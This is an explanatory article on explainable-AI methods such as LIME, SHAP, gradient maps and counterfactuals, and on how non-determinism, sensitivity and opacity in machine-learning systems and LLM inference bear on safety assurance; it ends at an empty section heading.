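# Explainable AI and non-deterministic software: what explanations deliver and what they cannot guarantee

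## What explainable AI is for and how its main methods work

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a family of methods that give people reasons for what a machine-learning system did. One method marks the patch of an X-ray that most affected a diagnosis, and another describes what change would have led to a refused loan being approved. Interest in the field grew in the 2010s, as neural networks and other models that learn from data overtook hand-written programs on many tasks, though nobody could read how these models worked. Engineers and regulators now look to XAI for help with systems whose failure can kill, such as driver assistance and medical devices. How much it can help them depends on why people have trusted such systems until now.

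### How conventional software earns trust

To program a car's collision alarm in the ordinary way, engineers begin by writing down what it must do, such as sound whenever the car is less than two seconds from hitting something. They break that requirement into smaller ones, write code for each, and keep a record linking every piece of code to the requirement it serves, so that a reviewer can trace either one to the other. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a life cycle that runs from requirements through design and coding to testing, with the key safety requirements refined at each stage. Where a regulator oversees the product, standards set out what the developer must do to gain approval.

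The team makes two checks throughout the process. Verification checks whether the code meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements suit the intended use. The alarm could pass every test of the two-second rule and still fail validation, because a tired driver on a wet road needs three seconds. Both checks contribute to assurance, which is justified confidence that a system behaves as intended, and safely, where people use it. Safety engineers also carry out a hazard analysis, which *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) describes. They identify the situations that put life at risk, weigh how likely and how severe the harm would be, and write further requirements wherever the risk is too high.

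Instead of following a hand-written program, a driving system can use a model that learned from recordings of real driving. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the model's outputs match the labels on the examples. The examples take the place of a written specification of what a pedestrian looks like as a pattern of pixels, so if they include no one pushing a bicycle, no document records the gap. In medicine, Jia and colleagues note, developers often use human performance as the standard instead. That performance varies from doctor to doctor, and doctors may disagree about the best treatment.

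The model also lacks readable logic, since it has weights where the older program had rules. This problem, called opacity, means that people cannot tell from a system's code or weights why it behaves as it does. Opacity is separate from non-determinism, because a system that behaves the same way every time can still be opaque.

Explanation methods address the unreadable logic and help indirectly with the missing specification. Jia and colleagues argue that when nobody has stated the requirements, explanations let clinicians check directly whether a model relies on valid clinical factors, so medical knowledge partly substitutes for written requirements. The argument is persuasive for a model that uses blood pressure and breathing rate, because doctors know in which direction each should affect the output. It is weaker for an image model, because no expert can list the pixels that should matter.

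### From rule traces to the DARPA programme

Early artificial intelligence was easier to explain. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing bacterial infections, worked from rules that people had written. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) quotes one: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. Such systems could explain a conclusion by showing the chain of rules behind it. But *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) notes that summaries of a system's inner workings often failed to give users the understanding they needed, and that the systems were too brittle for real-world use. The MYCIN rule also left the hard part, recognising a round organism under the microscope, to a person. Models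 that learn from images do this step too, but leave no record in words of how they did it.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the United States military, set up a programme to address the problem. David Gunning briefed prospective bidders on 11 August 2016 with the slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and work began in May 2017 on a four-year plan. Eleven teams developed explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA's definition, as Gunning and Aha report it, covers AI systems that give users the reasons for their output, make clear what they do well and badly, and enable users to predict how the systems will behave later. Predicting later behaviour goes well beyond giving reasons for a past decision, and safety work needs such predictions.

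The programme pursued three strategies. Some teams modified deep neural networks so that they learned more explainable features, others trained models with a readable structure from the start, and others experimented on a finished model from outside to infer a simpler approximation of it. The programme was based on the assumption that the most accurate models were the least explainable, which Gunning and Aha drew as a graph labelled "notional". Some of the programme's own results were evidence against this assumption. In his slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Matt Turek, a later manager of the programme, reported a technique that compares the evidence behind an image classification with the evidence the network had relied on in training. The technique raised accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%, with smaller gains on dogs and aircraft.

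### Five goals and how to tell whether a method meets them

People ask for explanations for different reasons. McDermid and colleagues identify eight interested groups, including hospital patients, accident investigators and insurers, and six purposes, including compliance, confidence and challenging a decision. This section distinguishes five goals, because success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

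Developers want explanations to help them find faults. A method meets that goal if it helps a person find a fault they would otherwise have missed, and if the repaired model then does better on fresh data. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested both conditions. To test the first, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 students trusted the model and 12 named snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow. The same students saw the same pictures twice, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations. The second look may therefore account for some of the change, but probably not for the whole rise from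 12 to 25.

For the repair half, the researchers used a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist. It scored 94.0% on messages held back from training, but 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. Explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training messages and almost always in atheist ones. Retraining it without many such words lowered its score on the newsgroup messages to 88.6% and raised its score on the web pages to 69.0%. Crowd workers with no background in machine learning also produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages, by reading explanations and removing irrelevant words. Each classifier took just under 11 minutes of work, spread over three rounds with new workers in each. Of the five goals, this goal has the firmest evidence.

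An operator, such as a driver or an intelligence analyst, wants to know when to act on the system's output. An explanation helps if the operator makes better decisions with it than without it, and in particular catches the system's mistakes. Gunning and Aha describe experiments that test this by comparing four groups: one gets full explanations, one gets partial explanations, one gets none, and one uses an ordinary system that cannot explain itself. Turek reports that users in the programme's studies, which had about 12,700 participants, preferred systems that gave explanations, but performed better only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to help. The effort of interpreting explanations could also make their performance worse.

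Someone refused a loan or parole may want to contest the decision. An explanation helps if it leads to grounds for a challenge that a reviewer can confirm, such as a wrong figure in the file or a dependence on race. It does not justify the decision. An applicant may learn that income counted most, but not whether it should have. McDermid and colleagues stress that explanation methods describe how a model weighted its inputs, and that the reasons for accepting that weighting have to come from the people who chose the data and the training.

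Before a system is used, a certifier needs evidence that it meets a stated safety requirement across the whole range of its intended use. An explanation of a single prediction covers only one sample from that range, but explanations can still help a certifier find the right questions to ask. McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks on 1,839 hospital admissions to predict whether an intensive-care patient was ready to come off a ventilator. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. The researchers then applied feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. In one network, age, gender and ethnicity had almost no importance, and the other inputs counted much as a clinician would expect. Age and gender had more importance in the other network, a difference that could not be seen from the accuracy figures. The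 researchers warn that a near-zero score for gender does not prove a network is free of bias. Jia and colleagues, who later built a safety argument for the same kind of system, concluded that explanation methods have a valuable role in the argument but are not sufficient in themselves to assure safety.

Scientists may hope to learn about the world from a model's explanations. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, list "understanding of the process being modeled" as one benefit of interpreting a model correctly. An experiment that does not use the model would have to confirm any such finding, because an explanation can be informative about the model but not about the world, as the wolf classifier's explanations were. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that most attribution methods compute associations,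 which become causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and data rarely satisfy.

### Local surrogates: LIME

An interpretable model, such as a short decision list, is simple enough that a person can follow its whole computation, so it serves as its own explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after training, and the original model stays as opaque as it was.

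One such procedure copies the model's behaviour in a small region. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used for the wolves. It looks for a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single input:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the complex model, x is the input being explained and G is a class of simple models. L measures how poorly a candidate g from G imitates f near x, and πₓ sets how much each neighbouring point counts. Ω(g) penalises complexity. The explanation ξ(x) is the candidate with the lowest sum of L and Ω(g). In practice the procedure has five steps.

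1. Split the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make thousands of variants of the input by switching off random selections of parts. In a text the words disappear; in a photograph the patches turn grey.
3. Run the complex model on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant z a weight that falls with its distance D from the original: πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). The number σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
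5. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs by weighted least squares, allowing at most K parts to have a weight. The six or ten weights that come out are the explanation.

The procedure uses only the complex model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. With 5,000 variants, it took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016 for a forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network. The choice of parts limits what LIME can express. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", for example, no list of patches can convey that, because the colour belongs to the whole picture. Because the variants in step 2 are random, a second run can return different weights.

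### Gradient maps

Explaining a neural network can take less computation because its internal arithmetic is accessible, even though people can't interpret it. The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses gradients to map which pixels matter to an image classifier. Near a given image I₀, the network's score for a class is approximately linear, S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀. One backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, computes w for every pixel. The map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image is in colour.

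The bright pixels in such a map are those where a small change would affect the score most. Researchers hoped that these pixels would lie on the object itself, and there was some evidence that they did. The team turned its maps into bounding boxes and entered a 2013 contest in locating objects. Its error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but the winner had trained on marked locations, while this network had trained on images labeled only with the names of the objects.

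Small changes are not always the ones that matter. Suppose a collision alarm has reached 0.99 because the radar shows an obstacle five metres ahead. Moving the obstacle to four metres leaves the output almost where it was, the gradient for distance is close to zero, and the map is dark at the very reading that set off the alarm. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deal with this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as an all-black image, to the real input x:

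IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The credits then sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. The user has to choose the baseline, and this choice affects the credits. With an all-black baseline, for example, a black pixel in the picture always gets zero credit because its xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero.

A third variant, Grad-CAM, is less noisy but shows less fine detail. It works on a late layer of an image network, where each channel is a coarse grid showing how strongly one learned pattern appears in each region of the image. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel, averages it over the grid to get one weight per channel, sums the weighted channels, and keeps only the positive values. The result is a blurry heat map that software can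 stretch over the original image.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. It does not assign credit for the output. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without knowing how the model works, and the lender reveals little about it.

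Finding a counterfactual is a search for the nearest input with the desired output y′:

argmin over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the squared gap between the model's output and the target, and the second is the distance from the real case. The search solves for x′, raises λ to give the gap more weight, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. For d, the three researchers propose dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of its typical spread in the data, and adding up the results. This sum favours changing only a few features, so the explanation can be stated in a sentence. Starting the search from several random points can produce several counterfactuals, which may help an applicant who cannot change the feature named in the first one.

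Which case counts as nearest depends on how distance is measured. In one test, researchers trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race, then searched for the smallest changes that would bring a student's prediction to the average. With plain squared distance, the nearest case for one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28 was a white student with a grade average of 5.3 and an exam score of 28.9. The grade average rose so much because plain distance treats one grade point and one exam point as equal steps, although grades span a far narrower range. After scaling by spread, the nearest case was a white student with 3.4 and 33.4, which, unlike the first, is a possible record.

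The counterfactual in that result includes a change of race, which shows that the student's treatment depended on race. Someone contesting a decision could use this as evidence. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the decision was independent of race, because it describes only one way to get a different outcome, and another way may involve changing race.

### Shapley values and SHAP

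Credit for a joint result is an old problem in game theory. Several players earn a sum together, and each player's contribution depends on who else is taking part. Lloyd Shapley's answer of 1953 was to let the players arrive one at a time in random order, note how much the total rises as each arrives, and average that rise over all possible orders. For a model, the features are the players and the output is the sum to share:

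φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S of features that leaves out i

Here d is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are available. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering of all the features.

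Lundberg and Lee applied this rule to model predictions under the name SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that add up one credit per feature, only Shapley values have three properties together. The credits and a base value sum to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero credit, and a feature's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features.

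The proof takes v as given, but choosing v requires judgement. A model trained on complete inputs has no setting for "radar unavailable", so the missing reading must be replaced with other values. One option is to use radar values from other recorded cases, whatever the camera shows. Another is to use only radar values that tend to occur with this camera image. The two options agree only when the features are independent of one another, and sensors pointed at the same road are not. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers have catalogued at least four different quantities called Shapley values in model explanation, and advise authors to name the one they computed.

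An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features. For 20 features that is 1,048,576 subsets, and each further feature doubles the number. SHAP therefore samples. The simplest way is to draw random arrival orders and average what each feature adds. Kernel SHAP, which is more economical, adapts LIME's regression. It draws a sample of subsets, fills in the missing features from background data, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model by weighted least squares. In place of LIME's distance weight it uses

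π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset of one feature weighs seventy times as much as a subset of five. The reason is that a feature's effect is clearest when it stands nearly alone or when it is nearly the only one missing. For the empty set and the full set the weight is infinite, which forces the fit to match the model exactly at both ends. Run over all subsets, the regression returns the exact Shapley values; run over a sample, it returns an estimate.

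### A worked example: radar and camera

A collision alarm uses a radar reading and a camera reading. Its alarm probability is 0.10 with neither reading, 0.30 with the radar alone, 0.50 with the camera alone and 0.90 with both. How much of the 0.90 is due to each reading?

Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two possible orders. If the radar comes first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.30, an increase of 0.20. If it comes after the camera, it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90, an increase of 0.40. Its average contribution is 0.30. The camera adds 0.40 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, an average of 0.50. The two averages sum to 0.80, the difference between 0.10 and 0.90.

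A more direct approach is to start from the full input and remove one reading at a time. The probability falls by 0.40 without the radar and by 0.60 without the camera. These drops sum to 1.00, although the two readings together raise the probability by only 0.80. The sum is too large because the readings reinforce each other. Together they raise the probability by 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects (0.90 − 0.30 − 0.50 + 0.10). Removing either reading loses all of this extra 0.20, so the sum counts it twice. The Shapley rule gives half of it to each reading.

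LIME's regression, fitted to the same four probabilities with no limit on the number of features, gives a result between the two. If all four combinations count equally, the weights are 0.30 for the radar and 0.50 for the camera. As the neighbourhood narrows and the case with both readings missing counts for less, the weights move towards 0.40 and 0.60. The result also depends on the baseline. If the radar is already on in the baseline, the whole rise of 0.60 is attributed to the camera. Sarpong and Commey find the same pattern with the product of two numbers and describe each of their two answers as valid relative to its baseline.

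| Question | Radar | Camera | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How should the rise from no readings to both be shared out? (Shapley) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| How far would the probability fall if this one reading were lost? (removal) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Which straight-line rule best imitates the alarm near this case? (LIME, with one missing reading counting half and two counting a quarter) | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
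| What did the camera add once the radar was on? (changed baseline) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The choice of row matters to a safety engineer. Suppose the alarm sounds whenever the probability is above 0.35, and the engineer wants to know what happens if the camera fails. Subtracting the camera's Shapley credit from 0.90 gives 0.40, so the alarm would seem to still sound. But the true probability without the camera is 0.30, and the alarm stays silent. A counterfactual search over single sensor failures would have found this immediately, because losing the camera is the only single failure that silences the alarm. Without the radar, the probability is still 0.50.

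## Non-determinism, unpredictability and opacity

Researchers developed explanation methods for models whose workings people cannot read, but some writers on safety now also recommend them for software that can give different results for the same input. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) makes this case for British hospitals. The health service's standards for clinical software assume that the same input always yields the same output. Gigiu writes that AI systems can produce different outputs from identical inputs, so safety officers should include SHAP values, LIME weights and heat maps as evidence in the documents the standards already require. In the trade press, *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) calls explainability crucial for certifying aircraft systems.

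Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The outputs of an AI system vary from run to run, or surprise people.
2. So passing tests does not settle how the system will behave.
3. An explanation shows why an output arose.
4. So explanations restore the assurance that tests cannot give.

Step 3 assumes that a post-hoc explanation is true of the model. Step 4 assumes that it can count as evidence in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a stated use. Critics dispute both assumptions. An earlier problem is that people call a system "non-deterministic" for several reasons, which have different causes and remedies. In the strict sense, a system is non-deterministic if its user can see the same input give different outputs on different runs.

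### Deliberate sampling

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A piece of software called the decoder then converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the highest score. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent, a language model connected to tools such as an order database. A customer wants a refund, and the agent's four possible next steps have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. For simplicity, each step counts as one token.

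| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for details | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order in about 64 of 100 runs and escalates the case in about 20, although nothing about the customer has changed. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the chance of an outright denial from 0.1% to nearly 8%.

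Developers want some of this variation. Engineers usually build randomness into language models so that the same input does not always produce the same response, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued this guidance with eight partner agencies in December 2025 for operators of critical infrastructure such as dams and traffic systems.

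The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that computes its whole sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. If two copies of a model start from the same text and the same seed, they compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and pick the same token. Their texts are still identical after that step, so every later token matches too. Sampling is random by design, but fixing the seed makes it repeatable. This does not make bad draws any rarer among those that other seeds would give.

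### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

An operator can also turn off the random draw by setting T = 0. The formula is undefined at that value, so software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding. The same prompt should then always produce the same text, but on hosted models it often does not.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis that Horace He led in September 2025, found that the usual hardware explanation for variation in LLM output is incomplete. According to that explanation, a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers on many cores at once, the cores finish in an unpredictable order, and rounding makes the total depend on that order. But when the lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were bit-for-bit identical. The analysis instead attributes the variation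 to three linked causes.

1. **Sums depend on order.** Computers keep a limited number of digits. With three significant digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 and the remainder disappears. Add 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtract 10²⁰, and the computer returns 0; do the subtraction first and it returns 0.1. When the lab summed eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders, it got 102 different totals, although the exact total is zero.
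2. **The order depends on batch size.** A server processes several requests together, as a batch, because this is faster. The GPU routines, called kernels, split each sum among the cores in whatever way is quickest, and the quickest split depends on how many requests are in the batch. The lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first row of a batch of 2,048. Some entries differed by as much as 1,669, in sums of 4,096 products that can each reach a million.
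3. **Batch size depends on other users.** A request that arrives at a busy moment shares its batch with many others, and one that arrives at a quiet moment may run alone.

Given the same complete list of requests, the server would produce exactly the same outputs. An individual user has no access to that list, so to them the output seems to change for no reason.

A rounding difference alters the text only where two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this happens in a small model that ranked the next token at 32,640 points. Running each input alone twice changed nothing. Moving from single inputs to batches of 32 changed the top token at 62 points (0.19%), where the two leading scores were always less than 0.05 apart. These rare changes matter because each token becomes part of the input for the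 next. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, compared answers from a batched server with answers to the same requests run singly. The paired answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

Thinking Machines Lab showed the combined effect by sending a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

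### The cost of repeatable output

To remove this variation, the lab rewrote the kernels so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. It had to change the kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. For attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, a standard kernel might split the sum into four pieces of 250 to suit the load at that moment. The rewritten kernel always splits it into pieces of 256, with the remaining 232 in a last piece. With the new kernels, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical.

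Making output repeatable slowed the server. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary server and 55 seconds on the first repeatable version. Better attention code cut the 55 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the average slowdown to about 34% in another server program. Gond and colleagues point to a slowdown that averages hide. When one request in a group of eleven needed repeatable output, all eleven had to go through the slower kernels, and the server's total output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens a second. Their system generates text at full speed, recomputes it in fixed-size windows, and goes back to the last matching token wherever the two versions differ.

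Repeatable serving is still an option that operators must turn on. The *Batch Invariance* page in the manual for vLLM, a widely used server program, still labels the feature as beta, and LMSYS recommends its version mainly for debugging and reproducing results. Even with the feature on, outputs are repeatable only on a given installation. Thinking Machines Lab warns that another GPU or software version may return a different value, and Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training–Inference Mismatch* that outputs can change with the number of GPUs that share the model. On an ordinary server, a fixed seed does not guarantee repeatable outputs either. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured shifts in token probabilities across GPUs and batch sizes. The shifts were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant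 between 0.2 and 0.8, where a small shift can change which token the same random number selects.

Some researchers think it is misguided to make inference deterministic. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes the practice and treats variability as essential to these models. Its argument matters for safety. With fixed kernels, the model would return the same birthplace every time, but the two candidate tokens would still be almost equally likely, and a tester who saw only one answer would not learn this.

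### Random training and learning in use

Training also introduces randomness. Developers usually start from random weights and present the examples in random order, so two training runs give different models. Numerical effects alone can also make the models differ. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reviews research which found that low-level differences in computation produced about as much variance as a change of seed. Engineers can suppress this variation too. The SGLang developers and a partner team made two separate training runs of one model produce identical curves.

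A model can be deterministic even if its training was random. A hospital that installs one trained model has one fixed function, though training could have produced others. When the vendor retrains the model, randomness enters again. The two ventilator networks that McDermid and colleagues compared had almost the same accuracy but differed in how much importance they gave to age and gender, so high accuracy in one version is weak evidence about which features the next version relies on.

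A model that keeps learning after installation is a harder case. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned AI" from "learning AI". Learned AI is trained beforehand and does not change while it operates, and each new version goes through safety assurance before use. Learning AI changes its own weights in operation, so the same radar picture may lead to a different output next month. Nobody can qualify every version of such a system, and the FAA concludes that assurance would have to cover the learning process itself.

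An agent's environment can also change. If a support agent consults a live database, a customer may get different answers to the same question on Monday and Tuesday because someone updated the order in between. Hydari and Iqbal list webpages, clocks and timeouts among the things that no random seed can control.

### Sensitivity and opacity

A system that always gives the same output for the same input can still give a very different output when the input changes slightly. Suppose a collision alarm sounds whenever its computed probability of a collision exceeds 0.35. A small fluctuation in the radar reading that moves the probability from 0.349 to 0.351 will set it off, as its designers specified.

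Engineers easily mistake this sensitivity for non-determinism, because a camera on a moving car never delivers the same image twice. Two frames taken a moment apart may look identical to a person yet differ in thousands of pixels. Engineers can distinguish the two by replaying one recorded frame, since the output of a non-deterministic system can change on replay, while that of a system that is only sensitive changes just between frames. Both contributed in the Feynman experiment, where rounding introduced a tiny, random-looking disturbance that led to a different sentence because two tokens were nearly tied.

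Unpredictability in the everyday sense, where nobody can tell beforehand what a system will do, can result from non-determinism, sensitivity or opacity. Three systems show how these causes can occur separately.

Randomised quicksort is a standard way to sort a list. The program picks one item at random, moves smaller items before it and larger ones after it, and repeats this on each part. The list is always sorted correctly, but the running time varies, and so may the order of tied items, such as two patients of the same age. Anyone who has read the dozen or so lines of code knows why. The probabilities can also be calculated. The program compares two items only if one of them is the first it picks from the stretch of the sorted list that runs from one to the other. If that stretch contains k items, including the two at its ends, the chance of this is 2/k. Adding up these chances for all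 pairs in a list of 1,000 gives an average of about 11,000 comparisons. The worst case is 499,500 comparisons, which happens only if every pick is the smallest or largest item remaining. The chance of that is less than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰.

**A frozen network on fixed hardware** can be deterministic but opaque. A pedestrian detector in a car might process one frame at a time, always on the same chip and with the same software. It draws no random numbers and does not share the chip with other users' requests. If its kernels add numbers in a fixed order, as those that compute a language model's scores do, replaying a frame gives exactly the same output, down to the last bit. Even so, engineers cannot tell from its weights why it missed a particular pedestrian.

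A hosted language model is both non-deterministic and opaque. Its output can vary because the decoder samples tokens at random, other users' traffic changes the token scores, and the provider may replace the model without notice. Its weights are as hard to interpret as the detector's.

| System | Does the same input give the same output? | Can people tell why it behaves as it does? | What testing leaves open |
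|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised quicksort | Yes, apart from running time and the order of ties | Yes | Nothing of importance, as the odds are known |
| Frozen network on fixed hardware | Yes | No | Its outputs on inputs that nobody has tried |
| Hosted language model | No | No | Its outputs on new inputs, and how often they differ on old ones |

### How regulators use the word

Official papers disagree about which row of that table applies to AI. The FAA's roadmap describes learned AI in terms of "fixed and deterministic algorithms", and the agency's scientific adviser on AI told an advisory committee that learned AI creates deterministic algorithms (Pham, 2024, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). An earlier FAA paper, *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, refers instead to the "evolving, non-deterministic nature" of AI algorithms. It warns that existing assurance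 practice requires repeatable and deterministic results, which many AI technologies do not give. The roadmap itself, a few pages after defining learned AI, calls for testing tools that suit the "stochastic nature of AI".

The research plan assumes that developers will "lock" an algorithm, so that it no longer learns, before they deploy it. This assumption removes much of the conflict, because a locked detector that does not use sampling does not evolve and gives repeatable results on fixed hardware. The plan's other concerns still apply, since engineers cannot trace the detector's behaviour to written requirements and struggle to define the range of inputs to test. The FAA roadmap identifies the same traceability problem in learned networks, where the chain of requirements ends at the weights. The locked detector is deterministic, but it is opaque because nobody can trace thousands of weights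 back to a requirement about aircraft.

The CISA guidance keeps these problems more separate. It mentions the randomness of language models when it describes the technology, and its table of risks lists lack of explainability and drift in different rows. Drift occurs when a model becomes less accurate because conditions no longer match its training data. The guidance suggests that operators ask for clear documentation of how a system reaches its decisions, but on reliability it advises that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants.

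### Do the first two steps hold?

Step 1 joins two complaints with an "or", and they need different evidence. The first is that outputs vary, which is true of a hosted language model but not of the frozen detector. Gigiu attributes variable outputs to model parameters, training data or random inference, but only random inference makes one installed system answer the same input differently. Changing the parameters or training data produces another system. The second complaint is that outputs surprise people, which is true of both the language model and the detector. The detector's surprises come entirely from opacity and sensitivity.

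The conclusion in step 2 is sound, though variation is only one of the reasons for it. Where outputs vary, a single pass shows only one of many possible outputs. If a fault appears in 8 runs out of 1,000, as the minority birthplace did, ten repetitions will miss it 92% of the time (0.992¹⁰). With enough runs, repetition can still measure the fault. About 3,000 independent runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate on that input is below one in 1,000. Hydari and Iqbal therefore advise operators to measure success rates and variance over many runs, and to look at actions more than wording, because a few different tokens can turn an order lookup into an escalation.

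The runs must also take place under the conditions of real use. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that, for one model on one GPU, batching had no effect on inputs of 512 tokens at the three batch sizes they tried. At 384 tokens, it changed the scores at more than half of the steps for two of those batch sizes. An engineer who tested only the longer input would record perfect repeatability and miss the variation at the shorter length. A provider who tests on a quiet server could similarly miss variation that appears under load.

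One run of the frozen detector establishes its behaviour on that frame and hardware, so repeating the run adds nothing, and its behaviour on every other frame remains unknown. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of just ten by ten pixels, far more than anyone could test. Conventional software cannot be tested exhaustively either. Nobody tests a collision alarm at every possible speed and distance, but engineers can read its two-second rule and reason from the cases they tried to the ones they did not. The detector's opacity prevents this, which is why step 2 holds for it. Step 2 holds for a system that learns in use because its test results become outdated as it changes. Quicksort is random, but its behaviour can be assessed by calculation alone.

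### What an explanation can reach

Feature attributions and counterfactuals are responses to opacity. If a heat map shows that a pedestrian detector responds more to the kerb than to the person, a tester knows to test it on pedestrians in open car parks, where there may be no kerb. The explanation reduces uncertainty about the detector that would exist even if its output never varied, and makes surprises less likely.

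Feature attribution cannot explain why the same input produces different outputs. In Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman experiment, the prompt and generated text were identical across all 1,000 runs up to the 103rd token, where some runs continued with "Queens" and others with "New York City". Feature attribution could not trace this difference to any part of the input, because the cause was the batch size, which is not an input feature. It also would not have shown that the runs split 992 to 8. Thinking Machines Lab found the split by counting the outputs, and removed the variation by rewriting kernels.

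An explanation can do a little more when the randomness comes from deliberate sampling. If the arithmetic is repeatable, the same customer message always gives the support agent the same 0.019 chance of denying the request, so an attribution can show which words raise that chance. But the 0.019 comes from the model's output, and the explanation only divides it up. Over an answer of a thousand tokens or a chain of tool calls, the chance of a harmful outcome depends on a vast number of possible paths, so operators have to estimate it by running the system many times.

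Because LIME samples randomly, it can produce two different explanations of the same output, even when the detector is frozen.

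## Explanations that change from run to run

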